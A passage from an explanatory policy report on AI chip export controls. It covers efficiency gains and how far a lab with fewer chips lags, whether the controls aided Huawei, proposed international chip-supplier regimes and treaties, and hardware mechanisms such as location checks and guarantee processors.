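Developers can also get more out of the chips they have. They can choose better training data, calculate with shorter numbers, or design a model that uses only some of its parameters for each word. Epoch AI's data give an idea of the gains:

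| Model | Released | Operations used in training | ECI score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 2.1 × 10²⁵ | 126 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | December 2024 | 3.3 × 10²⁴ | 133 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | December 2025 | 4.2 × 10²⁴ | 146 |

DeepSeek-V3 came out 21 months after GPT-4 and scored higher, with less than a sixth of the training computation. That means the computation needed to train a GPT-4-level model halved about every eight months. V3.2 then improved greatly on V3 with only 27 per cent more training. But V3.2 can also reason at length before it answers, so some of the computation moved from training the model to running it.

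An older Epoch AI estimate, repeated in EA Crux Project's *Compute & Hardware*, also has training efficiency doubling every eight months, with a range of 5 to 14 months. Across that range, a fixed set of chips would do 1.8 to 5.3 times as much useful training each year as the year before. In January 2025, Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, guessed that the yearly gain was about fourfold. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach et al., 2025) found much slower progress for small models, because the largest improvement of the past decade helps mainly at large scale.

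Amodei and other supporters of controls reply that the same methods help American laboratories. If two laboratories become twice as efficient, the one with ten times as many chips still has ten times the effective computing power. DeepSeek publishes many of its methods, so its competitors can adopt them quickly. If Gundlach and colleagues are right, some methods produce larger efficiency gains for the laboratory with more chips.

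But a large gap in chips can produce a fairly short delay, because the whole field moves so fast. Suppose that the computation used to train leading models grows 4.5 times a year, in line with the estimate of four to five times on the same EA Crux Project page, and that algorithms become 2.8 times as efficient. Effective computing power then grows about 12.7 times a year. If a smaller laboratory grows at the same rate and uses equally good methods, it falls behind by

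delay in years = ln(leader's computing power ÷ its own) ÷ ln(12.7).

| Computing power compared with the leader | Delay |
|---|---|
| One half | 3 months |
| One quarter | 7 months |
| One tenth | 11 months |

In this model, a control that halved a laboratory's computing power would delay its next AI system by only about three months. That delay would be hard to detect, because Epoch AI's estimates of the gap change by two months when it changes its definition of catching up. The delay might still matter to a company trying to win customers, or to a government that needs time to repair its computer systems.

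### Did the controls help Huawei?

Nvidia argues that the controls hastened the rise of its Chinese competitors. In May 2025 its chief executive, Jensen Huang, called the controls a failure and said they had given Chinese companies more energy and government support. Before 2022, Chinese internet companies had little reason to put up with Huawei's software when Nvidia's chips were faster and already familiar to their programmers. Once these companies could no longer buy Nvidia's chips, their orders to Huawei paid for its research and their engineers found the faults in its products.

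Sales data fit this account. Epoch AI found that Huawei overtook Nvidia as China's largest source of AI computing power after H20 exports paused in 2025.

The opposing view is that Beijing would have promoted Chinese chips anyway. The government set up a national chip investment fund in 2014 and announced its Made in China 2025 plan for industrial self-sufficiency the next year. Huawei presented its first Ascend chips in 2018, four years before the American thresholds, and Hugging Face's *On the Shifting Global Compute Landscape* dates Chinese chip development to well before the AI boom. When the United States allowed H20 sales again in July 2025, China restricted imports of the chip, which it would have had little reason to do if it merely lacked foreign chips.

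The import restrictions do not refute Nvidia's argument, however, because three years of changing American rules may have convinced Beijing that it could not rely on Nvidia. The two explanations can also both be true, since a government plan can create a chip industry that then gains customers because of foreign controls.

A few observations would help to separate them:

- **Purchases when both kinds of chip are available.** If Chinese companies kept choosing Huawei without pressure from Beijing, the controls would probably have created a lasting change. If they went back to Nvidia, the change would have depended on the controls or on Beijing's orders. Continued smuggling points to the second outcome for now.
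- **The timing of investment.** Nvidia's account predicts more investment and software work soon after each American rule. XMC began building its high-bandwidth memory line in early 2024, months before the United States restricted such memory. That fits Beijing's policy better, unless XMC saw the restriction coming.
- **Goods that nobody restricted.** The machines that bond dies into stacks are mostly outside the controls, yet the Chinese toolmaker Naura has developed one. If Chinese firms gained customers equally fast in many unrestricted markets, the chip controls could not be the main cause.

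Even if the controls increased demand for Chinese chips, Huawei cannot yet meet that demand, so the first result would be more investment and better software. So far, the chips China lost to the controls probably outweigh the extra ones it made. *China's AI Chip Deficit*, an article from the American think tank the Council on Foreign Relations, argues for keeping the controls and estimates that three million H200s would provide more computing power than China could produce itself until 2028 or 2029. Nvidia's argument is therefore mostly about the 2030s, when Chinese suppliers might be strong enough to compete abroad.

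### What would a proper comparison need?

Measuring the thresholds' effect requires an estimate of what Chinese companies would have bought without them. Nvidia said in November 2023 that China and other restricted destinations had recently provided 20 to 25 per cent of its data-centre revenue. The same share of the world's 20 million H100-equivalents would be 4 to 5 million, more than twice what ChinaTalk counted inside China. That estimate is probably too high, because American companies increased their spending so quickly after 2023 that China's share would have fallen even without the thresholds.

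The researcher would then need to know which chips each laboratory had when it trained each model. Chinese companies bought a great many before each rule took effect. ChinaTalk, using Epoch AI's data, gives these estimates of legal purchases from Nvidia:

| Chip | Legal to buy until | Number bought | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | October 2022 | 198,000 | 62,000 |
| A800 | October 2023 | 121,000 | 38,000 |
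| H800 | October 2023 | 116,000 | 116,000 |
| H20 | April 2025 | 1,495,000 | 224,000 |

DeepSeek used 2,048 H800s for V3, less than 2 per cent of those in the table, and released the model 14 months after the United States restricted the chip. V3 is good evidence that the 2022 threshold was too loose, but it cannot show whether the stricter 2023 rule worked, because the 2022 rule had allowed the H800.

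Stockpiled chips matter less as the world builds more of them. The first three rows of the table add up to about 217,000 H100-equivalents. According to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don’t use most AI compute*, the world's stock of AI compute tripled in 2025, so these chips made up about 3 per cent of it at the start of the year and 1 per cent at the end. An export rule may therefore have little effect on Chinese models for a year or two and a larger effect later.

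The best available method would be to compare Chinese laboratories that lost access to chips at different times, while allowing for their budgets, staff, training methods and use of foreign data centres. Companies keep most of this information secret. Researchers would also need to know when each model's training ended, since a company can finish a model months before releasing it.

The same delay applies to the November 2026 limit on renting chips abroad. Existing operators have until February 2027 to get a licence, and a model trained on rented chips before then might not appear until that summer.

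## Could a group of supplier states enforce a shared AI chip list?

The United States applies its chip thresholds abroad mostly through its own law, and allied governments object when that law goes further than theirs. A supplier regime for AI chips would instead use a control list that the supplier states agreed on. No such regime exists, but researchers have drafted several, which differ most on whether China would be a target or a member.

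### What the proposals would control

Belfield (2025), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, describes the American controls of October 2022 as the start of a non-proliferation regime for AI chips, because they affect buyers worldwide and rely on Japan, the Netherlands, Taiwan and South Korea. Haydn Belfield, a researcher at the University of Cambridge, wants to develop them into a Secure Chips Agreement modelled on the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT). Its members could export large numbers of advanced chips only to countries that met the standards of a new International AI Agency for regulating the most powerful AI models. He would build the agreement in four steps:

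1. Each chip gets a unique identity number, and companies report transfers to a registry. Reports from six companies would be enough to start: Nvidia, TSMC, Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta.
2. Auditors check the registry at random. If a chip goes missing, its last recorded holder is responsible.
3. Members require chips to have security features, such as a way to confirm their location.
4. Members stop selling large quantities to countries outside the agency.

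*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) proposes something closer to an ordinary supplier regime. As in the Wassenaar Arrangement, governments would share a control list and issue their own licences. An international council would set thresholds for speed, memory bandwidth and connection speed. Unlike Wassenaar, the regime would also classify buyers and limit how many chips each could have. It would be part of a larger system for pausing the training of dangerous AI models, with national production quotas that the paper compares to OPEC's limits on oil.

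The broadest design covers possession of chips as well as trade. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis et al., 2025) contains a treaty drafted for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American group that believes AI much smarter than people would threaten human survival. Members would have 120 days to move every cluster of more than 16 H100-equivalents into a declared facility that inspectors could visit. The treaty would also ban training runs of more than 10²⁴ operations, about a third of what DeepSeek used for V3. Scher and his co-authors concede that governments do not yet have the political will for it.

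### Which governments would have to join?

A regime that covered advanced logic, high-bandwidth memory (HBM) and lithography would need five governments:

| Item | Governments needed | Main firms | Supply in China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advanced logic | Taiwan, South Korea, United States | TSMC, Samsung, Intel | SMIC |
| HBM | South Korea, United States | SK Hynix, Samsung, Micron | CXMT, at the sample stage |
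| Advanced lithography | Netherlands, Japan | ASML, Nikon | None proven in volume |

That is fewer than the seven governments that founded the Missile Technology Control Regime. The number of firms is also small by the standards of older regimes. Belfield notes that each dual-use item on the Nuclear Suppliers Group's list has between 6 and 59 manufacturers, while many steps in making an AI chip have only one to three.

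A longer list would need more member states. Al Ramiah and colleagues would also track lithography lenses from the German company Zeiss and die-bonding machines, some of which come from Austria. Malaysia and Singapore make no advanced AI chips, but a registry would work poorly unless their governments let auditors into data centres and warehouses there.

Taiwan is the hardest of the five to fit into an international body. Al Ramiah and colleagues suggest that the G7, the OECD or the United Nations could convene their council. Taiwan belongs to none of them, and neither South Korea nor the Netherlands has its own seat in the G7. Nuclear nonproliferation offers a precedent for including Taiwan without making it a member. As Scher and colleagues point out, Taiwan is outside the NPT but says it considers itself bound by the treaty's principles, and it admits international inspectors under an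 agreement with the United States and the International Atomic Energy Agency. A chip regime could copy this arrangement, although China might object.

### China as an outsider, an exporter or a member

Belfield wrote in September 2024 that a Chinese chip supply chain was years if not decades away. That judgement now looks too confident for logic chips, since SMIC already makes Huawei's AI processors. But Huawei cannot yet meet demand at home, so for now a group of five could refuse chips to a third country with little risk that China would supply that country instead.

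The position would change if China had chips to spare. Epoch AI expects Chinese HBM alone to let Huawei make about a million H100-equivalents in 2028. If China exported a tenth of them, those 100,000 H100-equivalents would be about 0.1 per cent of Nvidia's expected output that year, too little to matter to a group that wanted to preserve an overall lead in computing power. A group enforcing the superintelligence treaty could tolerate far less leakage, because it would want to prevent any dangerous training run, and the same chips would be enough for 6,250 clusters of 16 H100-equivalents each.

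If China joined, the group would need a different purpose, because China would have no reason to help keep chips from itself. It might agree to keep them from third parties, as the Soviet Union agreed to do with nuclear technology. It might also accept limits on its own AI development if the United States accepted the same ones.

The superintelligence treaty relies on such a bargain. The United States and China would be the first two members of its executive council, and each would have a veto. Members could normally buy one another's AI chips, so Nvidia could sell its best products to inspected data centres in China. The whole council would have to approve each sale of chipmaking equipment, however. Scher and colleagues treat equipment more strictly because a factory can turn out chips for much longer than the few years a chip stays useful, and because a country might join the treaty, build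 a chip industry and then leave.

This rule would let the United States keep blocking sales of extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machines to China. But as drafted, it also covers sales within a member country and between other members. China could therefore stop an American toolmaker, or ASML in the Netherlands, from supplying Intel's factories in the United States. The United States would be unlikely to accept that, since it would give China control over equipment that China can't make.

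Belfield expects the International AI Agency to consist of American allies, because of the rivalry between the United States and China, Chinese objections to the chip controls and American fears of espionage. He considers his agreement less hostile than the present controls because China could in principle regain access to advanced chips by meeting the agency's standards. In practice, though, China would have to submit to an agency run by its rivals. Belfield also expects critics to call the agreement unfair, as they do the NPT, because it would allow some countries to have a dangerous technology and not others. He says Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates, both large buyers, might resent losing access.

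A group aimed at China can therefore let its members build as much as they like, while one that includes China has to restrain its members too. Most inspections would then take place in the United States, which by one estimate has 72 per cent of the world's AI computing power.

### A threshold for chips, inputs or data centres

| Where the threshold applies | Who must cooperate | What officials can count | How quickly it ages |
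|---|---|---|---|
| Finished chip | Countries that design and make chips, plus those where traders resell them | Chips and their TPP | Within a few years, as ordinary chips get faster |
| HBM and equipment | South Korea and the United States for HBM; the Netherlands, Japan and the United States for machines | Memory stacks and machines | Slowly, unless manufacturers find substitutes |
| Data centre | Every country that hosts large data centres | Chips, total TPP and electricity use | Quickly, as training methods improve |

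Officials have the most experience with thresholds for finished chips. Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, cite 3A090 as evidence that an imperfect threshold can still work. They argue that after the October 2023 revision, buyers turned from legal workarounds to smuggling, which suggests that the entry covered the right chips. Their argument broadly holds for training chips, though Nvidia kept designing other products just below the limits.

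Onni Aarne and James Petrie would probably exempt gaming cards, even fast ones. They reason that a company or government could not collect enough of them for a large data centre without attracting attention. The exemption would spare millions of ordinary buyers and let officials concentrate on data-centre chips, most of which belong to a few large companies.

Thresholds for inputs need fewer governments to enforce them, and the items are easier to classify. The American HBM threshold is 2 gigabytes per second per square millimetre, while ordinary graphics memory reaches about 0.4. If graphics memory doubled its bandwidth density every three years, an assumed rate, it would reach the threshold in about seven years. However, a chip designer may be able to avoid HBM altogether, as Huawei seems to have done with the Ascend 950PR.

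Input controls also take effect slowly. The HBM that Chinese firms stockpiled before the American restriction lasted into 2026, and SMIC still makes AI chips with the older lithography machines it already owns.

A data-centre threshold lets governments limit the total computing power in one place, however many weak chips an operator links together. The superintelligence treaty sets two limits, a TPP of 253,184 and 1,280 gigabytes of memory, the combined figures for 16 H100s. A cluster that exceeds either one must go into a declared facility. Fourteen H20s would exceed the memory limit with only 13 per cent of the TPP limit. The American limit on renting computing power to Chinese companies, 12 million TPP, is about 47 times the treaty's TPP limit.

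Scher and colleagues chose 16 H100s partly because of training time. At a realistic but optimistic speed, 16 H100s would take about a week to perform 10²² operations, the level at which the treaty requires inspectors to approve a training run, and two years to reach the prohibited level of 10²⁴. The chips would also have cost about $500,000 in 2025, so few private individuals would own that many.

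Such small clusters are hard to find. Scher and colleagues think intelligence agencies can easily find a data centre with 100,000 H100s and probably one with 10,000. They are unsure about 1,000 and expect the search to become quite difficult below 100. An operator might also divide a training run among several small sites. The treaty treats chips that work together on a task as a single cluster, but inspectors would first have to discover that the sites were working together.

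### How should the threshold change?

The example below shows what happens to a chip threshold as products improve. It assumes that the fastest AI chip starts at a TPP of 16,000 and an ordinary graphics card at 2,000, and that both double every two years. Nvidia's data-centre GPUs have doubled their 16-bit speed faster than that, every 1.4 years. All three thresholds begin at 4,800, or 30 per cent of the fastest chip's TPP.

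| | Start | Year 2 | Year 4 | Year 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fastest AI chip | 16,000 | 32,000 | 64,000 | 128,000 |
| Ordinary graphics card | 2,000 | 4,000 | 8,000 | 16,000 |
| Fixed threshold | 4,800 | 4,800 | 4,800 | 4,800 |
| Threshold at 30% of the fastest chip | 4,800 | 9,600 | 19,200 | 38,400 |
| Threshold reset to 30% every four years | 4,800 | 4,800 | 19,200 | 19,200 |

Under the fixed threshold, the ordinary card needs a licence after about two and a half years. Officials then have to process licence applications for many harmless sales or raise the threshold, as they repeatedly did for computers in the 1990s.

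A threshold tied to the fastest chip never covers the ordinary card. But by the sixth year, a restricted buyer can get a chip with a TPP of just under 38,400, more than twice that of the best chip at the start. Such a threshold suits a group that wants to stay ahead of a rival, but it doesn't stop the rival from reaching a particular level of computing power. It would also make planning harder for chip designers, because a competitor's new product could change the limit. A rule that covered only the ten fastest models would be easy to manipulate, since Nvidia could push an old chip off the list by releasing several variants of a new one.

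Scheduled reviews let officials consider evidence that a formula leaves out, such as new military uses. In the example, however, the ordinary card needs a licence for about 18 months before the review, and then the threshold quadruples all at once. If members decide by consensus, any one of them can block the review and leave the threshold fixed.

A threshold meant to prevent dangerous AI may have to fall instead of rise. According to Scher and colleagues, better methods cut the computation needed for a given level of ability to about a third each year. If that continued, 5.3 H100s could do next year what 16 can do today, and after three years a single H100 would be more than enough. Soon after that, one of today's best gaming cards would be fast enough, though it might not have enough memory. This is why the treaty also restricts research into better training methods, which would be much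 harder to police than chips.

Al Ramiah and colleagues propose that a panel of experts lower the limit on training computation whenever a new model matches an older one with less computation. DeepSeek-V3, for example, outscored GPT-4 on Epoch AI's index with about 16 per cent as much training computation, so the panel might lower a limit of 10²⁵ operations to about 1.6 × 10²⁴. The panel would still have to choose which tests of ability to use, and a company could hide an advance by not publishing its model.

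Existing AI laws have the same problem. The European Union's AI Act places extra duties on developers of models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, points out that the Act lets officials change this number but gives no formula for doing so, while the computation used to train leading models has doubled about every six months. At that rate, the successors to a model trained at the limit would use 16 times as much computation within two years.

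In an emergency, the head of the superintelligence treaty's technical body could change a threshold at once, but the change would lapse after 30 days unless both the United States and China approved it. No voting rule can stop a country that makes its own chips from ignoring the limit, so Aarne and Petrie expect members to renegotiate their thresholds continually.

### Can a chip show where it is?

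A registry records where a chip should be, and a location check can test whether the record is correct. In the method Belfield considers best developed, a trusted server sends the chip a coded challenge and measures how long the answer takes. The chip signs its answer with a secret key so another device cannot reply for it.

The extra delay for a chip diverted from Europe to China would be far longer than the few microseconds Belfield gives. A signal in optical fibre travels about 200 kilometres in a millisecond, so every 1,000 kilometres of distance adds about 10 milliseconds to the round trip. Suppose a server in Singapore checks a chip registered in Kuala Lumpur, about 300 kilometres away. If the response arrives within 10 milliseconds, the chip must be less than 1,000 kilometres from the server. A chip in Shanghai, about 3,800 kilometres away, would take at least 38 milliseconds to respond.

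The owner can delay an answer to make a chip seem further away but can't make it seem closer without copying the key to another device. The check is therefore only as secure as the hardware that protects the key. It is also less useful near a border, where moving the chip a short distance into another country barely changes the result. It doesn't show who is using the chip, so it wouldn't detect a Chinese company renting one in Kuala Lumpur.

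Some of this technology is already in use, including Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence software, but customers choose whether to install it, and smugglers would not. US Senator Tom Cotton introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025 to make location checks compulsory. The original bill would have given the Commerce Department 180 days after enactment to require them on advanced chips before export, and would have required exporters to report diverted chips. Such a law could cover most of the world's AI chips, because American companies design them, but it would not cover Huawei's.

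### Hardware limits and the fear of backdoors

Other proposals would restrict what a chip can do after its sale:

- **Networking limits** would stop an owner from linking chips into a large cluster. The 2022 threshold for transfer speed had a similar purpose, and DeepSeek worked around the H800's slower links. Al Ramiah and colleagues also cite research by Google DeepMind that trained models across chips with about a hundredth of the usual bandwidth.
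- **Offline licensing** would let a chip perform a set number of operations, after which its owner would need a new licence. Al Ramiah and colleagues report that manufacturers could add this to existing chips by a software update within a year, but that skilled owners could probably defeat it.
- **A guarantee processor** is a second, smaller processor sealed in a tamper-resistant case with the AI chip. It would watch the chip's work and could block a forbidden training run. Nobody has yet built one that is ready for use.

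Ansari rated 20 such mechanisms and found that those a treaty would need most are the least developed. For example, the H100 already counts its operations, but engineers designed the counters for finding faults, and an owner can access them through the chip's built-in software. Cloud companies can do more with the data they already have. In one set of tests, software recognised AI training with 95 per cent accuracy from signs such as electricity use and network traffic. No one has systematically tested whether it still works when a customer tries to disguise the training.

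Monitoring also raises concerns about privacy and security. A location check doesn't have to reveal what a chip is calculating, but competitors or spies who obtained a complete registry would learn how much computing power each company has and where. A remote off switch is more dangerous, because a hacker who gained control of it could shut down computers at a hospital or bank. Nvidia opposes such switches for this reason.

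The Chinese government has its own reasons for distrust. In July 2025 its internet regulator summoned Nvidia over alleged security risks in the H20, after American lawmakers called for tracking features in exported chips. Nvidia denied that its chips had backdoors, meaning hidden ways for an outsider to gain access. Aarne and Petrie acknowledge that such fears have some basis, since many people suspect the US National Security Agency of weakening two encryption standards.

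They suggest that rival countries could develop an open design together and justify each choice to one another. Alternatively, each chip could have two guarantee processors, one from each side, and shut down if their results differed. A backdoor in one would then be little use without a matching one in the other. As an illustration, they say this duplication might raise the cost from 5 to 10 per cent of the chip's price.

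Inspectors could also take apart a random sample of finished devices. If they examined one in every thousand, they would have a 63 per cent chance of finding at least one compromised device if there were 1,000, but only a 1 per cent chance if there were ten. Sampling at this rate would discourage a government from secretly altering enough chips for a large data centre. It would offer little protection against the theft of a finished AI model, which Aarne and Petrie say might require only one compromised device.

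The off switch also creates a political problem, because a member that broke the treaty could apparently block a decision to disable its own chips. Under the superintelligence treaty, the executive council could disable chips whose use inspectors were unable to verify. The council acts by consensus, which prevents the United States or China from switching off the other's data centres alone but also appears to give each member a veto.

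A group that wants to build these controls into hardware also has little time. Ansari cites an estimate that leading chip firms would need between 18 months and four years to develop the controls, and another four years to get them into enough data centres. If the firms began in January 2027, they would finish between mid-2032 and the end of 2034. In Epoch AI's optimistic case for China, Huawei could have chips to export by 2030, and those chips would lack the controls unless China had agreed to include them.
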